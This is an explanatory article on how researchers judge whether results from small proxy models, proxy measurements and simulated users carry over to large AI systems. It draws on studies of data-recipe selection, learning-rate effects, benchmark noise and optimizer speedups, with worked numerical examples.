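# How to judge whether a prototype's results transfer to the real model

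## What a stand-in replaces, and what it means for a result to transfer

AI researchers often need to know how a change would affect a system that is too expensive to experiment on. A developer may wonder whether a new training method will make its next large model more truthful, or whether a customer-service agent will follow company policy with real customers. The target system is the model, users, tools and conditions that the question is about. Researchers usually run the experiment on something cheaper, such as a smaller model, a shorter form of training, a quicker measurement or a simulated customer. A stand-in is any such substitute for part of the target system. A result transfers when it holds for both the stand-in and the target system.

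### Why researchers use stand-ins

The main reason to use a stand-in is cost. Frontier models, the most capable of their time, are now so large that their developers can train them only once, according to *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026). The research group Epoch AI projected in 2024 that the largest training runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027 if costs kept growing. A controlled comparison needs at least two runs, one with the change and one without, and usually several of each to separate the effect from chance. Small models make this affordable. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a complete training run of a 6.9-billion-parameter model took about 20,000 hours of processor time and cost about $35,000.

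Companies use most of their research computing for work other than the final training run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research and development computing in 2024, with only about a tenth going to the final training runs of released models. The share was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies. The rest went partly to experiments at various scales, synthetic data generation, and unreleased models.

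Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) point out in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* that recruiting real users for every evaluation is costly and makes comparisons hard to repeat. Testing with live software is risky because an agent with access to a real mailbox or payment account can send real messages and spend real money.

### The parts of a training run

A language model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of documents. Fine-tuning is a shorter, later stage on a narrower set of examples, such as conversations with a helpful assistant. The loss measures how badly the model predicts, and each training step adjusts the parameters to lower it. Hyperparameters are the settings that researchers choose for a run, such as how much text the model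 processes at each step. The learning rate, for example, controls how far each step moves the parameters; in *Alignment Pretraining* it peaked at 0.0003. A random seed is the number that starts the computer's random-number generator, which determines the initial parameters and the order of the data. Two runs that differ only in seed therefore produce slightly different models. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule.

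### The effect a researcher wants to know

König and colleagues treat research on large models as a problem of causal inference: a researcher wants to know what a change to the training would cause. They define the quantity of interest, the recipe-specific treatment effect, as

τ(a, y; ψ) = E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ]

ψ (psi) is the training recipe, meaning everything the developer controls in training: architecture, data, hyperparameters, and seeds. The treatment a is a change to that recipe, such as adding mathematical texts to the pretraining data. The outcome y is whatever the researcher cares about, such as a benchmark score. y(a) is the outcome with the change, and y(∅) is the outcome without it. E is the expected value, the average over the random variation that remains from run to run, and the vertical bar means "given". The effect τ (tau) is the difference between the average outcomes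 with and without the change.

Because ψ appears inside the brackets, an effect is always defined for a particular recipe. The effect of adding mathematical texts, for example, has no single value until we specify the model and the rest of its training.

An estimate of τ can fail on any of four kinds of validity, which König and colleagues adapt from a standard framework in the social sciences. Statistical validity holds when the estimate from a limited number of runs is close to the value that unlimited runs would give. Internal validity holds when that value reflects the effect of the intervention rather than some other difference between the groups. For example, newer models with a new architecture may score higher because their developers also used better data. External validity holds when an effect found in one setting also holds in the setting of interest. Construct validity holds when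 the intervention and the measurement represent the concepts in the research question.

A study can be strong on one of these and weak on another. In *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models, Lin (2025) stresses that the four are parallel, not hierarchical. Lin also gives an example of doubtful construct validity. Researchers had reported that GPT models hold human-like moral preferences, but a later team reversed many of those preferences by relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". A score that depends on the labels is poor evidence of a moral preference, however carefully the researchers ran the comparison.

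### Which substitution endangers which kind of validity

A proxy model is a smaller or less trained model used in place of the target model. It replaces the recipe ψ with a scaled-down recipe ψ′ and keeps the treatment and outcome the same. Because small runs take little compute, researchers can randomise properly and repeat the experiment, which ensures internal and statistical validity. The remaining risk is to external validity, because the effect may differ at the larger scale. More small runs cannot show whether it does, so researchers have to train a larger model to find out.

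Extrapolating from small runs sometimes works very well. König and colleagues cite DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, whose researchers accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from runs that used a thousandth of the computing. But extrapolation can also fail for reasons other than scale. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* that a slight change in learning rate can reverse which of two datasets looks better on the same small model. A proxy model also cannot show abilities that appear only in models above a certain size if it is smaller than that.

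Proxy treatments and proxy outcomes carry a different risk, which is that the team may measure something other than what it wanted to know. A proxy treatment is an easier intervention used in place of the real one. Suppose a team wants to know how much private text a model would reveal after pretraining on it, and fine-tunes a finished model on that text instead. The model can be the real one at full size, so the result doesn't have to carry over from a smaller model. But fine-tuning usually goes over the text several times, whereas pretraining typically shows it to the model once, often early, and the model tends to forget it afterward. The team will therefore tend to overestimate the leak. A proxy outcome is an easier measurement used in place of the one that matters. For example, some methods estimate a benchmark score from a small subset of its tasks. König and colleagues report that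 these estimates fail for the best-performing models, which are the ones a developer is trying to find.

EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About External Validity*, a guide for social scientists, quotes a broader, classic definition of external validity, which covers variation in "persons, settings, treatments and outcomes". Under that definition, all these substitutions would threaten external validity. The narrower usage of König and colleagues has a practical advantage because it separates two problems that need different checks. To check a proxy model, a team needs a larger model. Checking a proxy treatment requires the real treatment, but the team can make a first check on a small model by pretraining it with and without the private text and comparing the result with fine-tuning.

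### Simulated users, tools and environments

The framework of König and colleagues covers training but not the people and software that a finished model works with. To include them, let c stand for the conditions of use, meaning the users, tools and environment in which researchers measure the outcome. A simulated component, such as a language model that plays the customer, replaces c with an imitation c′. The treatment and the measurement stay the same while the setting changes, so the main threat is to external validity. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), changing only the model that played the user moved an agent's success rate by nearly 9 percentage points. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns that automated tests in controlled environments often overestimate how useful a system will be in practice.

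Construct validity matters when the simulated party does more than supply a setting. If the simulated user also grades the conversation, software has replaced part of the measurement too. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 simulators with 451 people on the same tasks, treating conversing and grading separately, and reports gaps in both. A claim about a particular kind of participant also requires the simulated participant to be of that kind. Zhu and Chang (2026), in *When Guardrails Look Effective*, built a hotel market in which language models played buyers and "self-interested" sellers. When they instructed the seller to press harder for profit, its profit fell from 57.5 to 33.8. They tried this on only three buyer profiles and call the result inconclusive, but it leaves open whether the market contained a profit-seeking seller at all.

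Their market also shows how easily an experimenter can change more than the treatment. In a first version, two protective rules appeared to raise total welfare by 87.4, 35.0 and 28.8 units across three model sizes. But the sellers under those rules also used a different offer format, and their buyers chose in a different way. When everyone used the same format and procedure, the three figures became +7.2, −13.9 and +23.8. Zhu and Chang count this as a failure of construct validity. It is at least as much a failure of internal validity, because the groups differed in more than the rules.

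Simulated people can undermine internal validity even when the experimenter changes only one thing. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, had a model play a shopper for 40 products at 11 prices each. A real shopper's history doesn't change when an experimenter changes a price. The model had no history, so it filled in the missing details to fit the price. When the price was higher, it also supplied higher prices for the last purchase and the competing product. Simulated demand rose and then fell as the price increased, while demand among about 1,000 real respondents fell, as it normally does.

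| Substitution | What changes | Example | Main threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy model | ψ becomes ψ′ | 1 billion parameters in place of 90 billion | External validity |
| Proxy treatment | a becomes a′ | Fine-tuning in place of pretraining | Construct validity |
| Proxy outcome | y becomes y′ | Loss in place of task performance | Construct validity |
| Simulated component | c becomes c′ | A language model in place of a customer | External validity; construct validity too if it grades or must embody a named role |

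Many experiments combine several of these substitutions, for instance by fine-tuning a small model and testing it in conversation with a simulated user. Each substitution adds its own threat to transfer, and checking one does not address the others.

### Existence, direction, ranking and size

König and colleagues state their formal conditions as equalities. For example, a proxy model is externally valid if τ(a, y; ψ) = τ(a, y; ψ′). Equality is a demanding standard, and for some stand-ins it makes no literal sense. An effect on loss cannot equal an effect on a benchmark score, because the two have different units. Many research questions need only a weaker standard. The *Validity* chapter of an online guide to trial design notes that external validity may mean only that a causal connection recurs elsewhere, or also that its magnitude does. For AI research, it helps to separate four things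 that may transfer.

The weakest claim is existence, meaning that the treatment also has some effect on the target system. Researchers often aim for this kind of claim when they work with model organisms, which are models they deliberately train to show a behaviour so that they can study it. Direction is whether the treatment helps or harms. Ranking is the order of several options from best to worst. Its natural measure is decision accuracy, the share of pairs in which the option that does better on the stand-in also does better on the target. Size is how large the effect is, which a researcher needs to know to weigh a benefit against a drawback or to say that a risk falls below some limit.

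If the sizes transfer, so do the other three. The reverse is not true, and ranking can transfer without direction, because methods can keep their order even when all of them change from helpful to harmful.

Researchers already score these separately. Wang and colleagues require only that the difference between two datasets have the same sign on the small model as on the large one. *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (2025) looks for a high correlation between scores at different sizes, such as 1 billion and 32 billion parameters. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026) reports how often simulated participants give an effect the right sign and, separately, how far off its size is. A stand-in can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Gui and Toubia cite a comparison across 70 studies of the US population in which GPT-4's predicted effects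 had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones but were systematically too large. That error can't be detected from the correlation, because doubling every prediction leaves the correlation unchanged.

In an invented example, a developer has three fine-tuning methods, A, B and C, intended to make a model refuse more harmful requests. The developer tries them on a small model and later, unusually, on the large one too. The figures are refusals per 100 harmful requests, averaged over several runs.

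| Method | Small model | Effect | Large model | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | | 90 | |
| A | 64 | +24 | 96 | +6 |
| B | 52 | +12 | 94 | +4 |
| C | 46 | +6 | 92 | +2 |

For method A, the effect on the small model is τ(A, y; ψ′) = 64 − 40 = 24, and on the large model τ(A, y; ψ) = 96 − 90 = 6. The ranking transfers: A beats B, A beats C and B beats C on both models, so decision accuracy is three out of three. The existence and direction of the effects also transfer. Their size does not, and could not have, because the large model already refuses 90 requests in 100 and can gain at most 10. A single correction factor would not fix the estimates, because the effect of A is four times as large on the small model as on the large one, while the effects of B and C are three times as large.

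Whether this matters depends on the decision. A developer that has to pick one of the three methods will correctly pick A. But suppose each method also makes the model refuse some harmless requests, and the developer will accept this only for a gain of at least 10 points. A and B both meet that threshold on the small model, but neither does on the large model.

If the large model with method C had refused only 88 requests, the ranking would still transfer perfectly, but C would do harm. If large-model runs that differ only in their random seed typically vary by 3 points, the 2-point difference between A and B is below the noise floor, the size of difference that chance alone produces. A developer that checked the ranking with a single large run of each method could then easily see B come out ahead and wrongly conclude that the small model's ranking had failed to transfer.

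## Choosing training data with small models

Developers routinely use small models to decide which text to pretrain a large one on. The candidates are often variants of the same web text: one with stricter removal of duplicate pages, another with only the pages that a filter rates as educational, a third with some computer code mixed in. Researchers call each variant a data recipe. At AI companies, according to Wang and colleagues, a data team typically picks the recipe and hands it to a separate team that trains the large model. The data team works in three steps:

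1. Train one small model on each recipe, with the same size and hyperparameters every time, so that the models differ only in their data.
2. Score all the small models in the same way, on a benchmark or by their loss on text held back from training, and rank the recipes.
3. Recommend the top recipe for the large model.

A company that follows this procedure trains the large model only on the top-ranked recipe, so it never finds out whether the ranking transferred. To test that, researchers must train the larger model on every recipe, which is why the "large" models in most of these studies have only about a billion parameters.

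### Scoring a ranking

With both sets of models in hand, a researcher can calculate decision accuracy, the share of pairs that both sizes put in the same order. A set of n recipes forms n(n − 1)/2 pairs. A rank correlation compares positions instead. The most common one is Spearman's:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between a recipe's positions in the two rankings, and Σ means the sum over all recipes. ρ (rho) is 1 when the rankings match, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 when they are unrelated. The benchmark scores in this example are invented.

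| Recipe | Small model | Position | Large model | Position | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 38 | 1 | 60 | 2 | 1 |
| Q | 36 | 2 | 64 | 1 | 1 |
| R | 35 | 3 | 57 | 3 | 0 |
| S | 31 | 4 | 52 | 4 | 0 |

The four recipes form six pairs. Only the order of P and Q differs between the two model sizes, so decision accuracy is 5/6, or 83%. The squared rank differences sum to 2, so Spearman's ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Guessing would get about half the pairs right, so a proxy model has to score well above 50% to be worth training.

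Neither number measures how much a ranking mistake lowers the real model's score. Here the developer trains on P and gets 60, when Q would have given 64. If the small models had swapped R and S instead, decision accuracy and ρ would be the same, but the developer would have picked Q and got 64.

### How often small models pick the better recipe

Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) tested in *DataDecide* how well small models predict which training data works best for a larger one. They trained 1,050 models, using 25 data recipes at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds for each combination. The work took about 820,000 hours of processor time. They averaged the 1-billion-parameter models' scores on ten multiple-choice benchmarks over the three seeds, then checked how often each smaller size picked the higher-scoring recipe across the 300 pairs of recipes.

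Comparing models with 150 million parameters identified the better data recipe in about 80% of pairs. Each tenfold increase in computing raised that share by roughly the same amount. The computing needed varied widely by benchmark. On ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, small models consistently predicted the winner with about a hundred-thousandth of the target models' computing. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the only predictions noticeably better than guessing came from partly trained copies of the target models.

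Some of the wrong calls may be due to chance. For some recipes, the scores of 1-billion-parameter models that differed only in their random seed had a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points, so the gap between two close recipes can be smaller than the noise.

A decision accuracy of 80% also doesn't show whether the errors are near the top of the ranking, where they matter. Suppose a ranking puts the worst of the 25 recipes first and the others in the correct order. It gets only 24 of the 300 pairs wrong, so its decision accuracy is 92%, but a developer who followed it would train on the worst recipe.

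A high correlation between small-model and large-model scores does not guarantee a good choice of recipe either. Viola (2026), in *Ninety-Six Percent Correct*, reanalysed the same models and found a correlation of 0.977 between the scores of the 530-million-parameter and 1-billion-parameter models, pooled across all recipes and benchmarks. Much of such a correlation can arise because the same benchmarks are easy for both sizes. Viola calculates that even with a correlation this high, choosing by the smaller models' scores could mean picking the worst recipe on every benchmark.

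Ranking recipes at a single small size gives the wrong order if one recipe trails another at 150 million parameters but overtakes it by 1 billion. Scaling laws, curves that describe how performance changes with size or computing, could in principle predict such crossovers. The developer trains models of several sizes on each recipe, fits a curve to each set, and picks the recipe whose curve is highest at the target size. Magnusson and colleagues tried eight versions of this method, and none led to better decisions than ranking at one size with the same amount of computing.

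They infer that crossovers are fairly rare, but they also report that the measured trends cross often and that real crossovers are hard to tell from noise. Extrapolation probably adds its own errors. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted several curves to independent samples of small runs, and the curves agreed well near the data but diverged beyond it. Fitting methods are still improving. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) reports more robust curves on the same 25 recipes, especially for lower-quality benchmarks.

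### How small the proxy can be

In *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025), Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry looked for the point at which a proxy model becomes too small. Their target model had 760 million parameters, and their smallest proxy had 40 million. They trained models of each size on ten datasets and measured the loss on six collections of test text. To see how closely the small models' losses followed the large models', they calculated R², the share of the variation in the large models' losses that a straight-line fit accounts for.

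A 57-million-parameter proxy, trained with 175 times less compute than the target, tracked it closely on most of the test sets. R² was 0.99 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for passages, and 0.97 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, but only 0.65 on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test. A 40-million-parameter proxy, trained with 370 times less compute than the target, still tracked it well on four test sets but poorly on SQuAD and TriviaQA. The TriviaQA result suggests that a fairly small reduction in a proxy's size can make it much less reliable.

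These ratios compare training computation, not model size. The smallest proxy had only 19 times fewer parameters than the target, and the rest of the difference came from training it on less text. If a developer used a 1-billion-parameter proxy for a 175-billion-parameter model and scaled the text in the same way, the target would take about 30,000 times as much computation as the proxy, a far larger gap than any in the experiment.

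The ten datasets also came from very different sources, including Wikipedia, books and scientific papers. This spread the losses widely, which makes a high R² easier to reach than it would be among 25 similar versions of web text. Khaddaj and colleagues also used a proxy to help select individual training examples for the 760-million-parameter model. The selected data beat random data at every proxy size they tried, but the advantage began to shrink once the proxy used about a quarter of the target's computing.

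A proxy can be informative about a task even if it performs poorly on it. On HellaSwag, some proxies scored no better than chance, yet their losses still closely tracked the large model's.

### How the learning rate can reverse a ranking

All these comparisons hold the hyperparameters fixed across recipes. Wang and colleagues argue that the goal should instead be to identify the recipe that performs best after its own tuning, because the team that trains the large model will tune the hyperparameters to whatever data it receives.

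They compared DCLM, a public collection of filtered web text, with a version that had duplicates removed more strictly, training a 125-million-parameter model on each with three seeds. At the lower of two ordinary learning rates, the original DCLM gave better results on both validation loss (the loss on held-back text) and the average of five benchmarks. At the slightly higher rate, the stricter version gave better results on both. A data team's recommendation would therefore have depended on its learning rate, which it probably chose by habit.

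A single training step is enough to see how this can happen. Let θ (theta) stand for the model's parameters and η (eta) for the learning rate. Let g be the gradient of the training loss, which gives the direction in which that loss rises fastest. One step moves the parameters from θ to θ − ηg. A Taylor expansion approximates a function near a point from its slope and curvature there. For the validation loss L and a small move s, it gives

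L(θ + s) ≈ L(θ) + v·s + ½ sᵀHs

where v is the gradient of the validation loss and H, the Hessian, is the table of its second derivatives, which describes its curvature. Substituting s = −ηg gives the change in validation loss from one step:

ΔL ≈ −η(v·g) + ½η²(gᵀHg)

The term v·g measures how well the direction in which the training data push the parameters matches the direction that lowers the loss on the validation text. The term gᵀHg measures how sharply the loss curves along the training direction. When it is large, a long step overshoots. The alignment term scales with η and the curvature term with η², so curvature hardly matters at a very low learning rate but matters more as the rate rises.

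Now compare datasets A and B. Write a for the alignment and b for the curvature term of each:

ΔL(A) − ΔL(B) ≈ −η(a_A − a_B) + ½η²(b_A − b_B)

If A has both the better alignment and the larger curvature term, it ranks above B only at learning rates below η = 2(a_A − a_B)/(b_A − b_B). With the invented values a_A = 1, b_A = 8, a_B = 0.8 and b_B = 4, the ranking flips at a rate of 0.1. At 0.05, A lowers the loss by 0.040 and B by 0.035. At 0.15, A lowers it by 0.060 and B by 0.075.

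Lourie and colleagues' results suggest that a fixed hyperparameter setting is more likely to be a poor one for a small model than for a large one. They tried many random settings at each model size and counted how many came close to the best loss. The share was 7.9% at 4 million parameters and 28.1% at 134 million.

### Training the proxy at a tiny learning rate

The thorough solution is to tune every small model separately, but that multiplies the number of runs. To avoid the extra runs, Wang and colleagues propose training the small models at a learning rate of about 0.00001 to 0.000001, which is 10 to 100 times lower than usual, and ranking the recipes by validation loss. At such rates the curvature term almost vanishes, so alignment determines the ranking.

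The Taylor expansion explains the reversal, but it doesn't prove that this remedy works. In the invented example, a tiny learning rate would pick dataset A, although B is better after tuning. B lowers the loss by 0.08 at its best learning rate, 0.2, while A lowers it by at most 0.0625. Experiments would have to show whether real datasets behave like this.

Wang and colleagues tested it on 23 recipes. Ten were different mixtures of the sources in the Pile, a public collection, three were well-known web collections, and the rest varied the strictness of a quality filter (six) or the removal of duplicates (four). They tuned the large models separately for each recipe, and the project took more than 20,000 training runs. At standard learning rates, the rank correlation between small and large models was below 0.75. When the proxies' learning rate was low enough, the correlation rose above 0.92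 for all three families of small model they tried. For these recipes, at least, good alignment and good performance after tuning mostly went together.

They also have a proof, but only for random-feature models. These are simplified networks whose inner layers keep their random starting values while training adjusts only the final layer. If such a network is wide enough and the learning rate is low enough, then with high probability it ranks two datasets in the same order as an infinitely wide network would. Training a real language model adjusts all its layers, so the theorem is only suggestive for real models.

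The largest target model in the experiments had about 1 billion parameters, and each run went through its text only once. The remedy might work just as well for models a hundred times larger or for training that repeats its data, but the experiments tested neither. Even so, a data team has good reason to try a low learning rate, because it takes no extra compute and the gain in correlation is large.

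The result also suggests that the 80% from Magnusson and colleagues could have been lower if they had tuned the large models to each recipe. They set the learning rate for both small and large models by a rule that depended on model size and not on the recipe, so their figure measures how well untuned small models predict untuned large ones.

### Measuring whether a benchmark can separate the candidates

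Validation loss is a convenient proxy for a model's ability. But Lourie and colleagues point out that equal loss goes with equal ability only when the training data are the same, and a data team changes the data. Benchmarks measure something closer to what developers care about, but many are too noisy to rank small models.

*Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a low-compute way to tell which benchmarks are usable. Signal is the gap between the highest and lowest model scores, divided by the average score. Noise is the standard deviation of one model's score over its last few checkpoints (copies saved during training), divided by that model's average. The signal-to-noise ratio is signal divided by noise. Suppose the candidates' scores range from 31 to 38 around an average of 34. If a typical model's score has a standard deviation of 0.5 points across checkpoints,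 the ratio is 7/0.5 = 14, and the benchmark can probably separate most of the candidates. If the standard deviation is 3.5 points, the ratio is 2.

Checkpoints from a single run give an estimate of the noise without retraining with new seeds. Heineman and colleagues tested this on 20 extra models and found that checkpoint noise closely followed the noise from new seeds and from reordered data. Across benchmarks, the signal-to-noise ratio had a correlation of 0.79 with decision accuracy, while signal alone and noise alone had little relation to it.

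Researchers can also use the ratio to improve a benchmark. In one test, they used 60-million-parameter models to predict results for 1-billion-parameter ones. Averaging each model's score over its last few checkpoints raised decision accuracy on a 30-benchmark average from 68.9% to 71.3%. Dropping noisy questions also helped. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, decision accuracy was 2.6 percentage points higher with only the 16 subjects with the best ratios than with the full test.

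The largest gains came from changing how the models were scored. Accuracy records only whether an answer is right, while bits per byte measures how low a probability the model assigns to the text of the correct answer, so it can show progress before the model gets anything right. The table shows how well 150-million-parameter models predicted the results of 1-billion-parameter ones; the ratios are for the larger models.

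| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise, usual score | Signal-to-noise, bits per byte | Decision accuracy, usual score | Decision accuracy, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (passage endings) | 11.8 | 14.9 | 74.3% | 95.3% |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 4.2 | 8.8 | 73.3% | 72.7% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46.0% | 76.7% |
| Minerva MATH (harder mathematics) | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51.0% | 90.0% |
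| Average of 30 benchmarks | 10.0 | 31.5 | 77.0% | 83.7% |

The mathematics results are probably weaker than these rows suggest. Heineman and colleagues define decision accuracy with the same score for small and large models, so the figures appear to measure how well small models predict the large models' bits per byte, which is easier than predicting how many problems the large models solve. When Magnusson and colleagues scored small models by the probability of the correct answer and large models by problems solved, decision accuracy on two programming benchmarks rose from near chance to about 80%. On two mathematics benchmarks it stayed near chance, and it passed 80% only when they scored the large models by probability too.

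### Predicting reasoning that small models cannot yet do

A larger model's performance in mathematics is hard to predict from small models because they solve almost none of the problems. In *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, larger models' accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, rose steadily during training, while a 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy fluctuated and trended downward overall.

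The measure that *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* introduces, rBridge, doesn't require the small model to solve anything. A frontier model first writes out its reasoning for each problem. The small model then reads that reasoning, and the researcher records how improbable it finds each token, meaning each word or piece of a word. Each token's contribution is

−log p(token) × w(token)

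where p is the probability that the small model gives the token and w is the frontier model's own confidence in it, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A lower total is better. The weights are meant to emphasise the steps that matter for the solution over line breaks and turns of phrase. Producing the reasoning costs less than $10 per benchmark.

In one experiment, a 1-billion-parameter model and a 13-billion-parameter model were trained on growing amounts of the same data. On average over six benchmarks, the small model's accuracy accounted for 30% of the variation in the large model's accuracy, while its rBridge score accounted for 87%. Nearly all of the improvement came from using the frontier model's reasoning as the text to predict, since the score accounted for 86.7% even without rBridge's weighting. With a 32-billion-parameter target model, the rBridge score accounted for 83%.

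That experiment tested the effect of more training, but a data team needs to choose between datasets, and there is less evidence on that. On the 25 recipes of Magnusson and colleagues, rBridge reached a decision accuracy of 80.8% with proxies of under 100 million parameters, using at least 100 times less computing than the best older measure. But the target models had only 1.2 billion parameters, and their scores on MATH500 were too erratic, so the test used two easier benchmarks. Only one comparison between datasets involved harder problems. A formula fitted on one dataset predicted the scores of a 7-billion-parameter model trained on another, and it picked the better dataset on all five benchmarks. Its error was under 1.5 points on four of them and 9.7 on the fifth. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one pair of datasets, so it is far from general.

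Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) improved on rBridge in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*. They also ran small models on expert solutions, but recorded simpler measures, such as how often the expert's next token is among the model's top few predictions. Their best measure ranked the 25 recipes as well as direct benchmark testing did, with about 10,000 times less computing. They also tested rBridge on a different task, ranking 18 finished reasoning models from six families. Its average rank correlation with real performance was 0.33, compared with 0.81 for a combination of their own measures.

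Another approach is to make the problems easier. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) gave small models hints drawn from a worked solution, so that even weak models scored above zero. They then modelled how accuracy changed with both the hints and model size. Using only small models, they forecast a much larger model's GSM8K score to within 3 points, while an ordinary scaling law missed by 13. The models differed in scale but not in training recipe, so the forecast doesn't yet show that hints help to choose data.

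### Keeping a shortlist

It is often safer to take several recipes forward than only the top-ranked one, because a ranking can be mostly right but wrong about which recipe is best. Lourie and colleagues estimate that one run at 1 billion parameters takes as much compute as 64 runs at 134 million. A developer with 25 recipes could therefore screen them all at the smaller size with about 40% of the compute of one large run, then train the best three at full size. The total would be about 3.4 large runs' worth of compute instead of 25.

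A shortlist helps only if the best recipe, or one nearly as good, is on it. When Wang and colleagues trained proxies at standard learning rates, even the best recipe on a short list could have a validation loss more than 0.25 higher than the best recipe overall. Tiny learning rates made that gap much smaller. For models too expensive to train even three times, *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* proposes using proxies under 100 million parameters to discard the weak recipes, then 1-billion-parameter proxies to rank the rest. There is some evidence for each step separately, but the combined procedure is still only a proposal.

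## Training methods whose benefit changes with model size

Developers also use small models to compare ways of training, such as different optimizers, which are the rules that turn each gradient into a change in the model's parameters. For these comparisons, developers often need to know how large the gain is as well as whether there is one. A 40% saving may justify rewriting the training software for a new optimizer, while a 3% saving may not.

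In most optimizers for language models, one step changes a matrix of parameters W as follows:

W ← (1 − ηλ)W − ηu

Here η is the learning rate and u is the direction that the optimizer computes from recent gradients. The weight decay λ shrinks the parameters slightly toward zero at every step. AdamW, long the standard choice, computes u separately for each parameter by dividing its average recent gradient by that gradient's typical size. Matrix-based optimizers, such as Muon and SOAP, compute u for a layer's parameters together. Muon averages the recent gradients into a matrix and adjusts it to have about the same strength in every direction, so that a few directions don't dominate the step.

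### What a speedup measures

If a new optimizer has a speedup of 1.3, that usually means AdamW needs 1.3 times as much text to reach the same loss. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) trained AdamW on several amounts of text, fitted a curve to its final losses, and used the curve to find how much text AdamW would need to match each new optimizer. If Muon reaches a loss of 3.2 after 10 billion tokens and AdamW's curve reaches the same loss at 13 billion, the speedup is 13/10 = 1.3.

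This measure doesn't include the time each step takes. Muon's extra calculations slow down each step, and if a step takes 10% longer, a 1.3x speedup falls to 1.3/1.1 = 1.18x in time. Ranganath (2026) warns in *Navigating LLM Valley*, a survey of optimizers, that the most efficient optimizer can differ depending on whether efficiency is measured in tokens, time or memory.

In *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026) compared the optimizers Muon and AdamW on language models of 18 and 34 million parameters. When both optimizers trained on the same amount of text, Muon's average loss over the run was 3.3% and 4.5% lower than AdamW's. But AdamW did better by 7.0% and 3.4% when both had the same training time. Muon processed text at less than half AdamW's speed because its optimizer steps took up more than half of the training time.

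They used standard code on a single processor, and the slowdown can be much smaller for large models with optimised code. Wen and colleagues put it at under 10%, so they compare optimizers by the number of training tokens. A small model can therefore understate a method's benefit at full size as well as overstate it.

### How an undertuned baseline inflates a gain

Developers of new optimizers had often claimed speedups of 1.4 to 2 times over AdamW. Wen and colleagues found that much of this came from poor tuning of the AdamW runs used for comparison. Several teams had trained AdamW with settings from the GPT-3 recipe, including a peak learning rate of 0.0006. On a model of about 100 million parameters, tuning the learning rate alone made AdamW up to twice as fast. In one of Wen and colleagues' settings at about that size, the best rate was 0.008, about 13 times the GPT-3 rate.

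An inefficient baseline inflates the measured speedup of a new optimizer. If the optimizer is really 1.1 times as fast and the baseline uses twice as much training text as it needs, the measured speedup is 2 × 1.1 = 2.2. With the same baseline, an optimizer with no real advantage would appear to be twice as fast.

Giving both methods the same settings doesn't make the comparison fair. The best weight decay was about 0.6 for the Lion optimizer but about 0.1 for AdamW, so any shared value puts at least one of them at a disadvantage.

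*Tune the Baseline First* (Xin, 2026) measured how much of a claimed gain remains after fair tuning. Xin tested a version of Muon that weakens weight decay as the learning rate falls. The tests used mixture-of-experts models, which activate only some of their parameters for each token. On the smallest model, with 1.9 million active parameters, the new version had a speedup of 1.52 over ordinary Muon when both used the same settings, but only 1.03 after Xin tuned each version separately. The remaining advantage was small but probably real, since the new version won with all four random seeds.

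Poor tuning also hid how the gain changed with size. The table shows how much lower the new version's loss was, in bits per byte.

| Active parameters | Advantage at shared settings | Advantage after tuning both |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 million | 0.035 | 0.0036 |
| 3.9 million | 0.031 | 0.0040 |
| 15 million | 0.024 | 0.0051 |

The advantage shrinks as model size increases when the methods share settings, but grows after tuning. The shared settings happened to suit ordinary Muon better at larger sizes, which narrowed the gap. The upward trend after tuning is tentative because the models are tiny and Xin trained the two larger sizes with only one seed per setting. But the comparison shows that an undertuned baseline can reverse a trend as well as inflate a gain.

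### A gain that shrank from 1.4 to 1.1

Wen and colleagues compared ten optimizers with a well-tuned AdamW on models of 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion parameters. They varied the amount of training text from 20 to 160 tokens per parameter. Twenty is the "Chinchilla" ratio, a common estimate of the best balance between model size and training text for a fixed amount of computation.

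To tune an optimizer, the researchers changed one hyperparameter at a time, kept any value that clearly lowered the loss, and repeated this until no change helped. In the larger settings, they retuned only the hyperparameters whose best values had shifted between the smaller settings. A full search for every optimizer at 1.2 billion parameters would have taken too much compute, so they fitted formulas to the best values found so far and used the predicted values. A full search for AdamW at that size confirmed that its predicted values were close to the best.

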